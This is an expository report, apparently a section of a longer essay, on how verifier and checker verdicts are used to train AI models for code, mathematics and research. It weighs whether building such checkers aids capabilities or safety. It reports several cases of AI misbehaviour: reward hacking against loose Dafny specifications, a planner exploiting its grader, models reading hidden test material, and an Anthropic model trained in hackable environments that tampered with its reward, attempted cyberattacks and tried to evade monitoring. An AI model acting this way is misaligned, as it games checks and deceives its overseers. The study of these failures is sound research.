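A model's own judgement can still improve its results considerably if the developer asks for it in the right way. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 20-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each problem and then compare them in pairs, as in a chess tournament, instead of grading each one individually. On hard problems, its success rate rose from 40.2% to 63.9%. When the model graded programs individually, it gave many of them full marks and so had no way to choose between them.

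Other verifiers score each step of an unfinished solution. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes how this lets a search drop a bad line of reasoning early and use its computing power on better ones.

### The value of a better score

Many checkers give a score and not just a pass or fail. For these there is a simple result about best-of-n selection, which Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. Measure the true quality of the candidates and the verifier's scores in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that the two together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation ρ. Then the candidate with the highest score is better than an average candidate by

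gain = ρ × (expected maximum of n draws).

The second factor is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The proof splits a candidate's true quality into a part that the score predicts (ρ times the score) and a remainder unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score makes the predictable part as large as possible but leaves the average remainder at zero. In a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting, the results stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula.

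With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 candidates, the gain is about 1.25 standard deviations. A perfect verifier achieves the same gain with six candidates. The formula also helps a developer decide whether to spend money on more candidates or a better verifier. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 costs ten times as much and increases the gain by 29%, while raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 increases it by 60% at any number of candidates.

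The exact numbers do not carry over well to messier cases. In a test where the candidates were small computer programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of what a perfect one would have. AI judges of real code had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 74%. This mismatch arises because a correlation describes all the candidates, while selection depends on whether the verifier orders the top ones correctly. Still, in every test Reddy M and Karmakar ran, more faithful verifiers got more out of the same number of candidates.

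### Training on the answers that pass

Selection requires many attempts at every new problem, but filtering makes the improvement permanent. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes the usual loop, which doesn't need anyone to write new solutions by hand. The model writes several solutions to each training problem, a checker filters them, the developer trains the model on those that pass, and the improved model writes the next batch.

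The paper also gives an example of a solution that reaches the right answer, 45, even though one of its steps says that 9 × 5 = 50. A checker that looks only at the final answer passes it, and the model then trains on the bad step. More generally, according to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), such a loop removes only the errors the verifier can detect.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran the loop with a very simple checker. The model had to write a complete video game from a one-paragraph description, and the checker only tested whether the game started without errors. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 finished games. It then made eight attempts at each description, and they retrained it on the games that started, together with the original 111. After three rounds, the share of its games that started had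 risen from 8.8% to 42.2% on four kinds of game it had never trained on.

The model learned more than the checker tested for. A game that starts may still be bad, but the share of games that both started and matched their description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%, according to a separate judge model that played no part in the training.

To find out whether the checker was responsible, the researchers repeated the first round with a lenient check that opened the project but ignored errors in its code. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of those started. Training on the same number of games selected by the lenient check left the model at 8.6%, compared with 13.6% when the strict check selected them.

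In a second experiment, on programming problems, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of false positives by keeping the training set at 1,300 solutions and varying the share that were correct. A fully correct set raised the success rate by 7.39 points, a half-correct set by 3.59 and a quarter-correct set by 1.89, so the benefit was almost exactly proportional to the share of accepted answers that were right. Rejecting correct answers had almost no effect. When they hid three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem but kept the training set the same size, the result changed by 0.03 points.

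If a reproducibility pipeline fails to reproduce most sound papers, a reported failure is weak evidence that a paper is unsound, and the pipeline may be too unreliable for the readers it was meant for. It could still be a good filter for training data, provided it rarely passes unsound work, because a developer with plenty of candidates needs only the ones that pass.

### Using verdicts as a reward

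Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, which filtering discards. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A single step works like this.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. The verifier scores each one. Suppose two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25.
3. The training program works out how far each answer is from the average and divides by the standard deviation of the group, here 0.43. The two passes get +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58.
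4. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the words in the passing answers become more likely and those in the failing answers less likely.

The verifier contributes only eight scores, each a one or a zero. It never gives the model a better answer and does not need to be able to write one.

If all eight answers fail, each score equals the average, so every number in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens often on hard problems. A verifier that scores how close each answer came avoids this, because it can rank one failure above another.

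In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program verifier's report as a reward for training a model. Developers almost always use such verifiers only once a model is finished, to test or select its output. The verifier is part of the programming language Dafny, and it tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just the inputs in a test. It divides this task into proof obligations, such as showing that the program never reads past the end of a list, and reports which ones it could not prove. A program earned credit for the weighted fraction of obligations it met, plus a large bonus for a complete proof. It lost points if the model had altered the specification or assumed something it was supposed to prove.

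The largest model they trained was an open model with 35 billion parameters. Training raised the share of held-out DafnyBench programs it could write and fully verify from 66.1% to 93.5%. The share rose from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, which comes from real Python projects and uses a different verifier, Nagini. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored 97.6% on DafnyBench and 97.3% on SWE-Proof. So on this narrow task, a checker's reports brought a fairly small open model up to about the level of a much more general commercial one.

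The figures are slightly inflated. For each run, the researchers reported the version of the model that scored highest on the held-back problems themselves. A second model, trained only to write proofs, also repaired some of the submissions. Without those repairs, the scores were 88.7% and 87.5%, still far above where the model began.

The verifier's detailed feedback on the model's own attempts helped more than either a pass-or-fail reward or a set of correct solutions. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the model reached 71.0% on DafnyBench, more than 22 points lower than with the detailed feedback. When the researchers instead trained it on correct solutions written by people, it reached 53.2%, which is worse than with no training at all. The skill also carried over to programs in Rust, which has a different verifier and was not used in training. The success rate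 there rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

If research checkers behave similarly, a report listing which of a paper's ten claims failed, and why, would be a much stronger training reward than a single red badge for the whole paper. Unfortunately, the same detail makes the report useful to an honest reader.

A model's pass rate can rise without its skill improving. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) describes a Dafny training run in which the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of this increase was reward hacking, in which the models satisfied loosely written specifications without solving the problem. After Tan removed the faulty problems and let the models revise their work, the pass rate still rose threefold, from 9.7% to 31.1%.

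Training also needs many verdicts. A modest run of 1,000 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers to each problem, uses about a million. A program verifier can supply them automatically. If each verdict instead required reproducing research, at about $12 per run as in the RECLAIM reproduction study, a million would cost about $12 million. This expense gives some protection for now against using reproduction checkers for training, but the protection will weaken as models get cheaper or builders find quicker ways to check.

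### Feedback inside the training loop

A checker can help to train a generator even when its verdict is not the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) continued training an 8-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. The model attempted a problem, then revised its solution over several rounds using written comments from a separate verifier. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the known one, and the verifier stayed fixed throughout.

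A model that cannot find the mistake in a solution can often find it when it has a correct solution to compare. The verifier was a copy of such a model, trained on comments the model had made with a correct solution in view, so that it would make similar comments without seeing one.

As expected, the generator got better at using comments. More surprisingly, Wu and Raghunathan found that its first attempts improved even without the verifier. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 tries, the success rate rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. On a somewhat easier set, it rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra training without the verifier brought no improvement. Anyone who has this generator therefore has a better producer and no longer needs the checker that helped make it.

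The outside verifier accounts for only part of the gain, though. In another version, the generator commented on its own attempts, and the correct solutions were used only for the reward. First-attempt accuracy, averaged over both sets of problems, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. Most of the benefit apparently came from practice at revising, which a developer can arrange without an outside verifier.

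The trained verifier made more difference while it was still present. After 20 rounds of comments and revisions, the two versions reached 43.3% and 39.4%. In a separate test, a generator without this extra training solved 27.4% of the easier set with the verifier's help, while a model four times its size solved 17.8% alone. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had up to 20 chances to revise, but it shows that a good checker can substitute for a larger generator.

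### Does learning to check teach a model to produce?

So far, a checker's output has improved the generator. Training a model to judge answers may also make that model better at writing them. If so, anyone who trains a good checker and publishes its parameters has also published a better producer.

A well-known puzzle about networks gives some reason to think that learning to check does not make a model better at producing. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, since it only requires confirming that no point is missing or repeated and that every step follows an existing link. Finding such a route can be extremely hard. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell valid routes from invalid ones.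 They scored each route by how much more likely the model had become to write it than before training. The same model was therefore both checker and producer, so one might have expected the two skills to improve together.

On new networks, the model scored the valid route above the invalid one 99.3% of the time. But when it had to write its own routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

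Razin and colleagues also prove that this can happen in general. Their score depends on the relative change in a route's probability. Suppose training makes every valid route 20 times as likely as before and makes no invalid route more likely. The scores then separate valid routes from invalid ones perfectly. But if the model's chance of writing a valid route was one in a billion before training, it is now one in 50 million, so the model will still almost never write one.

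Singh and colleagues found the opposite in *V1*, where they trained one 4-billion-parameter model to do both jobs. At each step the model wrote programs, and automatic tests showed which were correct. The model then compared the programs in pairs and earned a reward for scoring them accurately. A second copy was trained only to write programs. Both copies had eight attempts per problem, of which the first used four to write and four to judge.

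The model that had also learned to judge programs was better at writing them, although it had written half as many in training. Its success rate on the first attempt, with no selection afterwards, was higher by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three sets of programming problems. But the model still earned rewards for writing correct programs, so the experiment shows that practice at checking adds to practice at producing, not that it can replace it.

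Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that reward in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three small models only to judge whether their own solutions to maths problems were correct, and compared them with copies trained only to solve the problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training only to judge |
|---|---|---|
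| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The models trained only to judge solutions were about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them, and they wrote much shorter solutions. Training models to solve problems did little to improve their judging, as their accuracy at judging another model's solutions changed by between −4.6 and +4.4 points.

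The match in the table is less impressive for the smallest model, because neither kind of training improved it much. On one of the six test sets, where each model's answer was the most common of its several attempts, the untrained version scored 52.2%, the solver 54.2% and the judge 55.2%.

Two differences between the kinds of experiment may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model can check a Hamiltonian cycle without any of the skill needed to find one, but to check a page of algebra it has to redo much of the algebra. The maths and programming models could also solve some of the problems before training, and Chen and colleagues left out those on which every attempt had failed. Training probably made these models' existing ability more reliable, whereas the network model had no such ability to begin with. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, for example by training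 one model on checking tasks that overlap to different degrees with the matching production task.

If this is right, what a model learns from being trained as a research checker depends on the work needed to reach a verdict. Checking forecasts for consistency mainly requires adding probabilities, which will not teach a model to forecast. A reproduction agent has to repair software, write missing code and run experiments, so training a model to do this well teaches it research engineering, even though the tool outputs only a verdict. However, many of today's research checkers are general-purpose models given instructions and tools, and building one without further training adds no new skill to the model.

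### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean is the nearest thing to a perfect verifier. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically from the axioms. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so a proof that passes all of them is very unlikely to have passed because of a bug.

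In autumn 2026, automated checking let mathematicians accept a proof that none of them could have read. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines long, written in Lean. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a wrong proof.

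A kernel cannot determine whether the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. The reviewers therefore confirmed separately that the code states the original hypothesis and adds no unproved assumptions, as Techno-Science reports in *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). People only had to examine a short statement instead of 17 million lines. Alpöge does not yet understand all of the argument. This is close to the best case for using AI work that no human can evaluate.

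The same checker can help train the systems that write proofs. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and their combined score was enough for a silver medal. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that the company translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained AlphaProof on them with reinforcement learning. Tan describes Lean as the automatic judge in training both AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover, an open model. Neither Mint nor Techno-Science reports whether Anthropic trained Claude on Lean's results, so the evidence about training comes from AlphaProof, and the Riemann proof is evidence only of how a checker affects trust.

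Lean is a clear counterexample to premise 2. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, long before anyone trained a language model on its outputs. It still only accepts or rejects proofs. It became useful for training stronger producers because it almost never accepts a wrong proof, takes little compute to run and can check as many attempts as a developer submits. Reddy M and Karmakar observe that recent gains from reinforcement learning are concentrated in fields with a sound verifier that is easy to run, a pattern related to what some researchers call verifier's law.

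It is harder to establish how much of the progress in AI mathematics would have happened without Lean. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that did not have to write its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six Olympiad problems. This was a better result than AlphaProof's, although the problems were different. The spillover from a checker is only what it adds to developers' other methods of training a model, and they had other methods in mathematics because many problems have a known final answer.

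## Have research-checking tools been used to train AI that does research?

Since 2024, researchers have used the verdicts of research checkers to train models that write papers, plan studies, propose ideas and rerun experiments. The published examples cover evaluators of research, reproducibility pipelines and consistency checks. Premise 2 therefore fails in research as well as in mathematics and programming. But developers designed almost all of these checkers for training from the start. Those cases are not capability spillover in the strict sense, which requires a checker first made for safety, or at least for quality control.

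### Simulated peer review

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to review machine-learning papers and used its scores to train another to write them. The reviewer, CycleReviewer, was trained on 4,189 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and their human reviews. It writes several reviews of a paper, each with a score from 1 to 10, and averages the scores. It correctly predicted the conference's decision for 74% of papers outside its training data, compared with 75% for a single human reviewer.

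To train the writer, the researchers gave it the reference list of a recent paper and had it write three papers. CycleReviewer scored them, and training made the writer more likely to produce text like the highest-scoring paper and less likely to produce text like the lowest-scoring one. After several rounds, the average score of a 12-billion-parameter writer rose from 5.12 to 5.36, and the share of its papers that CycleReviewer would accept rose from 30% to 35%. Real papers accepted at major conferences averaged 5.69.

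CycleReviewer itself measured this gain, and there is good reason to distrust its scores. When the writer produces 100 papers and keeps the one CycleReviewer scores highest, the average score rises to 7.02, far above that of real accepted papers. Three human experts each read ten papers selected this way and gave them an average of 4.8, while the average ICLR submission got 5.5 from its human reviewers. The experts rated the papers above those of AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system, which averaged 3.6. But they did not rate any papers the writer produced before reinforcement learning, so their scores do not show whether that training helped.

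The writing model was also instructed to make up its experimental results, because running real experiments would have slowed the training. CycleReviewer reads only the text of a paper, so it could reward a well-described experiment that never took place. A model trained on this reward learns to write papers that look sound.

The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) presents CycleResearcher as an example of a broader approach that uses a generated review as the reward for improving the paper. A reviewer model can also help a producer without training it. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,445 ICLR records to predict a paper's review score from its abstract. On 100 later submissions, it correctly distinguished the better-rated ideas from the others 72% of the time, compared with 65% for human annotators and 53% for OpenAI's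 GPT-5.

The researchers used this model as a filter in a system that searches for better algorithms. A commercial model proposes ideas, the filter drops any with a predicted score below the conference's borderline, and the system writes and runs code only for the rest. In one test, the researchers also ran the 151 ideas the filter had dropped, and found that 108 failed and 43 worked. The system found a slightly better way to pack 32 circles than the best earlier results from people and from AI, but on six of its eight problems it only matched or fell short of the human record.

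### Rubrics taken from published papers

When a grader gives only a single overall score, good writing can easily earn a high one. A rubric makes this harder because the grader has to look for specific things. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta, used rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Carrying out each plan would have been much too slow and expensive, so they graded the text of the plans instead.

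1. A language model reads a published paper and writes down the goal its authors were pursuing, together with ten requirements that a good plan should meet.
2. The model in training sees only the goal and writes eight plans of up to 750 words each.
3. A frozen copy of the same model, whose parameters never change, grades the plans with the rubric in view. It counts a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan also breaks none of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.
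4. The reward for GRPO is the share of requirements met, with a penalty for plans that are too long.

One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read before using software tools. The rubric required a way to decide when to stop revising, which was not stated in the goal. A model with this rubric can usefully grade a copy of itself because it can notice the omission even if it would have made the same one.

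Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They found the trained model's plans sounder but more complicated, and preferred them on feasibility in only 36% of comparisons. This is the best evidence from human judges that a checker's verdicts can improve open-ended research work, but it covers only planning, since nobody carried out the plans.

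For medicine and other sciences, Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12% to 22%. Three commercial models graded the plans in those fields, and they are a poor substitute for experts. When such a jury compared the machine-learning plans, its agreement with the human experts was about 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training only on medical papers, the model wrote machine-learning plans that scored 15% higher than before, which suggests that it learned something general about planning.

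The planner also learned to exploit weaknesses in the grader. After about 120 training steps, the frozen grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did not. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The team used the planner from step 100 for its main results.

Experiments with a smaller planner, of 4 billion parameters, show how much the parts of the checker contributed. Training with the full checker raised the share of requirements the planner met from 12.0% to 29.7%. The planner reached 20.9% when trained without the rubrics taken from papers, and 19.8% when trained without the general guidelines. Training it to imitate reference plans instead lowered its score to 3.4%, much as imitating human solutions had made a model worse at writing verified programs.

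Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PaperGym* that a reader could infer 31% of the rubric requirements in Meta's machine-learning collection from the goal alone, so a model could earn part of its reward by restating the goal. Some of this overlap is useful, because a grader should check that a plan respects the constraints it was given. PaperGym reduces the overlap to 3.7% by taking its questions from a paper's aims and background and its reference answers from the methods and experiments.

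PaperGym also uses each rubric twice. In the first stage, a copy of the model that can see the rubric acts as a teacher. The model itself can't see the rubric, but learns to choose words as the teacher would. In the second stage, the rubric score is the reward. The table gives the average gains, in points out of 100, across five sets of research questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Teacher only | Reward only | Teacher, then reward |
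|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +3.0 | +0.3 | +5.6 |
| 4 billion | +2.4 | +2.0 | +5.0 |
| 8 billion | +2.1 | +2.1 | +4.8 |

The reward barely improved the smallest model until the teacher had prepared it. A rubric can therefore be more useful to a developer than its effect as a reward suggests, because it can also show a model in advance what a grader will look for. People still need to confirm these gains, because a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored all the answers and had also written PaperGym's own requirements. The best trained model averaged 38.6, well below GPT-5.1's 54.5.

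### Predicting which papers get cited

Researchers can also train a judge on citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair clearly cited more than the other. They trained a model called Scientific Judge to read the two titles and abstracts and predict which paper was cited more.

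Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7% for a model with 30 billion parameters and from 58.1% to 77.3% for one with 4 billion. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was swapped. GPT-5.4, a much more general commercial model, scored 81.6%. The trained models also improved on papers published after the training period, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, and at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had received better reviews. Real citations and review scores determined the correct answers, so the results do not depend on another model's opinion.

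The researchers then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each paper, Thinker writes a group of G ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins / (G − 1).

With eight ideas, for example, the judge would make 28 comparisons, and an idea that beat five of the other seven would receive 5/7, or about 0.71. This method doesn't require an absolute scale for the quality of ideas.

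After training, the 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 papers. When the researchers repeated the training with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter judge that had never learned to predict citations, the Thinker won 73.0% of the time. Since 50% would mean no improvement, most of the gain came from having any judge at all, and training the judge to predict citations added a smaller amount.

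Three commercial models decided these contests by majority vote, working from a title and an abstract. No one tested the ideas. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value, because a paper can attract them by covering a fashionable topic or by being wrong in an interesting way. Tong and colleagues point out that some influential papers get few citations at first. A model trained on this reward learns to propose work that looks likely to be popular, and it is unknown how much that overlaps with good research.

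### Reproduced papers as training grounds

A reproducibility pipeline can be more useful for training than an evaluator, because an agent that rebuilds a paper produces a working experiment with a known result. A developer can reward a model for matching or beating that result.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the AI laboratory Inherent (2026) rewarded an agent for reproducing published results. Their collection, Replica, has 242 training tasks from machine-learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and must recreate the figure by running experiments. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor. If the original experiment is too large for these limits, the agent has to devise a faithful smaller version.

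If the reward depended only on comparing the two figures, an agent could earn it by drawing the curve it expects. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then spends up to ten minutes inspecting the agent's code, output and record of work, and can rerun the code. It scores how closely the figures match, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements the method, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent cheated. The reward is the average score from three such inspections.

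The trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and delegates much of its coding to GPT-5.5. On the test tasks, 60% of the time it outscored both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working alone. On machine-learning tasks it did so 73% of the time, but it had trained on those. Before training, the same model had the same help from GPT-5.5 and was the weakest agent in the comparison, so access to GPT-5.5 does not explain the result.

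The judge that supplied the reward also produced these scores, and human experts agreed with it only loosely. When experts and the judge ranked the same attempts, their rankings had a correlation of 0.19, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. This is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because two experts' rankings had a correlation of only 0.30, and the researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which two automated judges disagreed. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had chosen attempts that the judge had already rated as clear wins.

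Faraday complicates the proposal to build checkers, because an agent that reproduces papers is the main component of a reproducibility pipeline. Falck and colleagues expect skill at reproducing papers to carry over to original research, since both require working out unspecified details. They tested this by changing the dataset or the claim in 20 tasks, so there was no published figure to reproduce. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. Nobody had compared the judge with human experts on such tasks, so the result only tentatively supports the suspicion that teaching a model to reproduce research also teaches it to do research.

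*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026, Princeton University) describes Scientist World, which rewards a model for beating a paper's published result. It starts as an ordinary reproducibility pipeline. Once agents have reproduced the paper's main result, other agents set the rules, hold back some of the tests as a hidden check, and package the problem as an environment where another agent can try a different method. The first release has 1,000 of these environments, none of them reviewed by a person. The median paper needed less than half an hour on one graphics processor, because the researchers favoured papers that needed little computing and let the agents shrink the experiments.

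They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 examples from other agents' attempts in these environments. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that agents had already tried, with the measured results as the reward. To test the model, they had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out its ideas on ten papers left out of the training. A score of 0 means an idea does as well as the paper's own method, and 100 is the average size of the difference that a reference group of leading models made. The median score was 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning.

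This gain is stronger evidence than a preference for one plan over another, because the scores came from experiments. But the sample was only ten papers, and about two thirds of the improvement came from imitation. Imitation also depended on the environments, since its examples came from agents working in them, but it did not use the verdicts as a reward.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, has built similar environments for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and uses them to improve further. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), named for this purpose, contains 210 environments in 18 fields. One agent turns a paper into a task with an automatic scoring program. Another reproduces the paper's method without seeing the first agent's version, and a reviewer agent checks the result.

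One of them asks for a program that estimates the weather from incomplete and noisy observations. The starting program has an error of 1.786, the paper's method 1.390, and an idealised solution 1.156. On a scale from 0 for the starting program to 1 for the ideal, the paper's method scores

(1.786 − 1.390) / (1.786 − 1.156) ≈ 0.63,

and a model that gets above 0.63 has beaten it. At least one of four models beat the reproduced method in 68 of the 120 environments tested. The researchers did not train any model on these results, so RSI-Forge is evidence that companies are preparing to train on reproductions, but not that it works. It also shows how much checking such a reward needs. Four fifths of the environments in the main set required repairs, and in 22 of 480 series of attempts, a model got hold of hidden test material or another run's graded record.

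Training on reproduction may cost much less than the $12 million estimated earlier for a million verdicts. Faraday's training used 80 attempts per step for at least 461 steps, or about 37,000 attempts, which would cost about $440,000 at $12 each. The idea generator from Scientist World learned from only 1,500 verdicts, all left over from earlier attempts.

### Agreement as a reward

A consistency check can supply a reward without a rubric, a published result or a known answer. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. If 9 of 16 attempts give 45, those nine score 1 and the other seven score 0. This test is simpler than the checks for forecasters because it needs only one question.

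In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined how this kind of training fails. When few of the model's answers agree, the most common one is often wrong, and the model learns the mistake. When nearly all agree, training reinforces the same approach until the model stops exploring others.

Their method handles each question according to how much the answers agree. If agreement is low, the model checks the leading candidates itself, and the one it selects replaces the majority answer. If none passes, the program skips the question in training. If agreement is moderate, the program accepts the majority answer. If agreement is high, it also uses that answer to train the model as a checker, and gives a small bonus to correct solutions of unusual length to preserve variety.

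This raised first-attempt accuracy on six sets of reasoning problems, including competition mathematics, by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary test-time reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 18.7 points. On some problem sets, an extended version beat training on the correct answers by up to 5 points. The researchers scored the models' output against known answers, so these results are more objective than ratings of research plans. However, the baseline already used agreement as its reward, so the gains measure the improvement over that baseline, not the total effect of rewarding agreement.

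The experiments used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was research. The more elaborate checks for forecasters also probably would not work as a reward on their own, because a model could pass every check on pairs of opposite events by giving each event a 50% chance, without knowing anything about the world.

### What the builders made the checkers for

None of these checkers began as a safety tool. Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer to provide rewards, and Tong and colleagues planned Scientific Judge as a step towards Scientific Thinker. The Meta team wrote its rubrics to train planners. Falck and colleagues designed their judge to give steady scores because reinforcement learning needs them. RSI-Forge and Scientist World also test how well models do research, but their builders presented them as training environments from the start.

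Some of the material did come from quality control. ICLR's reviewers wrote their reviews to help decide which papers to accept, and those reviews were later used to train both CycleReviewer and the filter in AlphaResearch. The clearest case of reuse is the list of seven guidelines in Meta's grader. Goel and colleagues based it on an earlier study of common faults in AI-generated research ideas and on benchmarks such as HealthBench, which grades models' answers to medical questions. *PaperGym* then adopted the list from Meta. The small planner did much worse when the list was left out of the reward. This comes close to spillover in the strict sense, although the developers reused a few lines of criteria rather than a working tool, and the original purpose was evaluation in general, not safety.

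These experiments also roughly indicate how much a better checker helps developers who already have an ordinary one. Training the judge to predict citations added 8.5 points to Thinker's win rate. When Goel and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter grader with a 30-billion-parameter one, their small planner's score rose from 21.7% to 23.3%, though part of that may be due to a training run twice as long. Developers can get a useful reward from a general-purpose model with good instructions, so r in the inequality s > c + r depends on how much better a published checker is than such a model.

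It is unknown whether the same gains would appear in the strongest models. Most of the trained models here have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and several improved only to a level that larger models had already reached. Faraday is an exception, but it relies on one of those larger models for much of its coding. A company that trained a leading model on the verdicts of someone else's safety checker would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that this has not happened.

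## Does training a model on a checker's verdicts help or hurt safety?

In the inequality s > c + r, training on a checker's verdicts appears only as r, which counts against safety. This leaves out two ways such training affects safety itself. Developers will train their models on some reward whatever safety researchers build, and a good checker may replace a worse one from which models were learning to cheat. But once a developer has trained a model to satisfy a checker, the checker's approval is weaker evidence that the model's work is sound.

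### How a bad reward teaches cheating

Reward hacking starts when the checker wrongly passes a cheat, and training reinforces it just as it would an honest success. This can happen even if the model has no information about how the checker works. If cheating passes more often than honest work, training makes cheating more frequent.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows how little searching it takes to find a wrong answer that fools a faulty checker. Ray deliberately put ordinary programming mistakes into checkers for maths answers, commands to software tools and short programs, and wrote a stricter version of each. The faulty checkers accepted between 56% and 87% of wrong answers. A search that could see only the reward found a wrong answer that fooled the maths checker within two tries in 94 of 100 runs, and within four tries in all of them. When Ray optimised against this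 checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were right by the stricter standard. With the stricter checker as the reward, both figures were 76%. The experiment used no language model, and the search chose from a fixed set of answer templates, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in real training.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain why their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments, meaning practice tasks together with whatever scores them, as one source of the problem. Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model in 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, that model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, although the researchers found no evidence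 that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. Fixing the checkers in such environments is safety work, even though those checkers are used only to supply a reward.

### One change, two gains

The best evidence that a better checker makes a model more honest comes from *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team (2026). The team trains models to fix bugs in real software, and rewards a model when its fix passes tests taken from the original project.

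These tests may not match the written task, so the team built a quality judge, an AI agent that discards tasks with unclear instructions or tests that check something else. The tests also examine only the finished software, so they cannot distinguish a model that worked out the repair from one that found an existing solution. In one analysis, attempts that found an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so they were rewarded more often.

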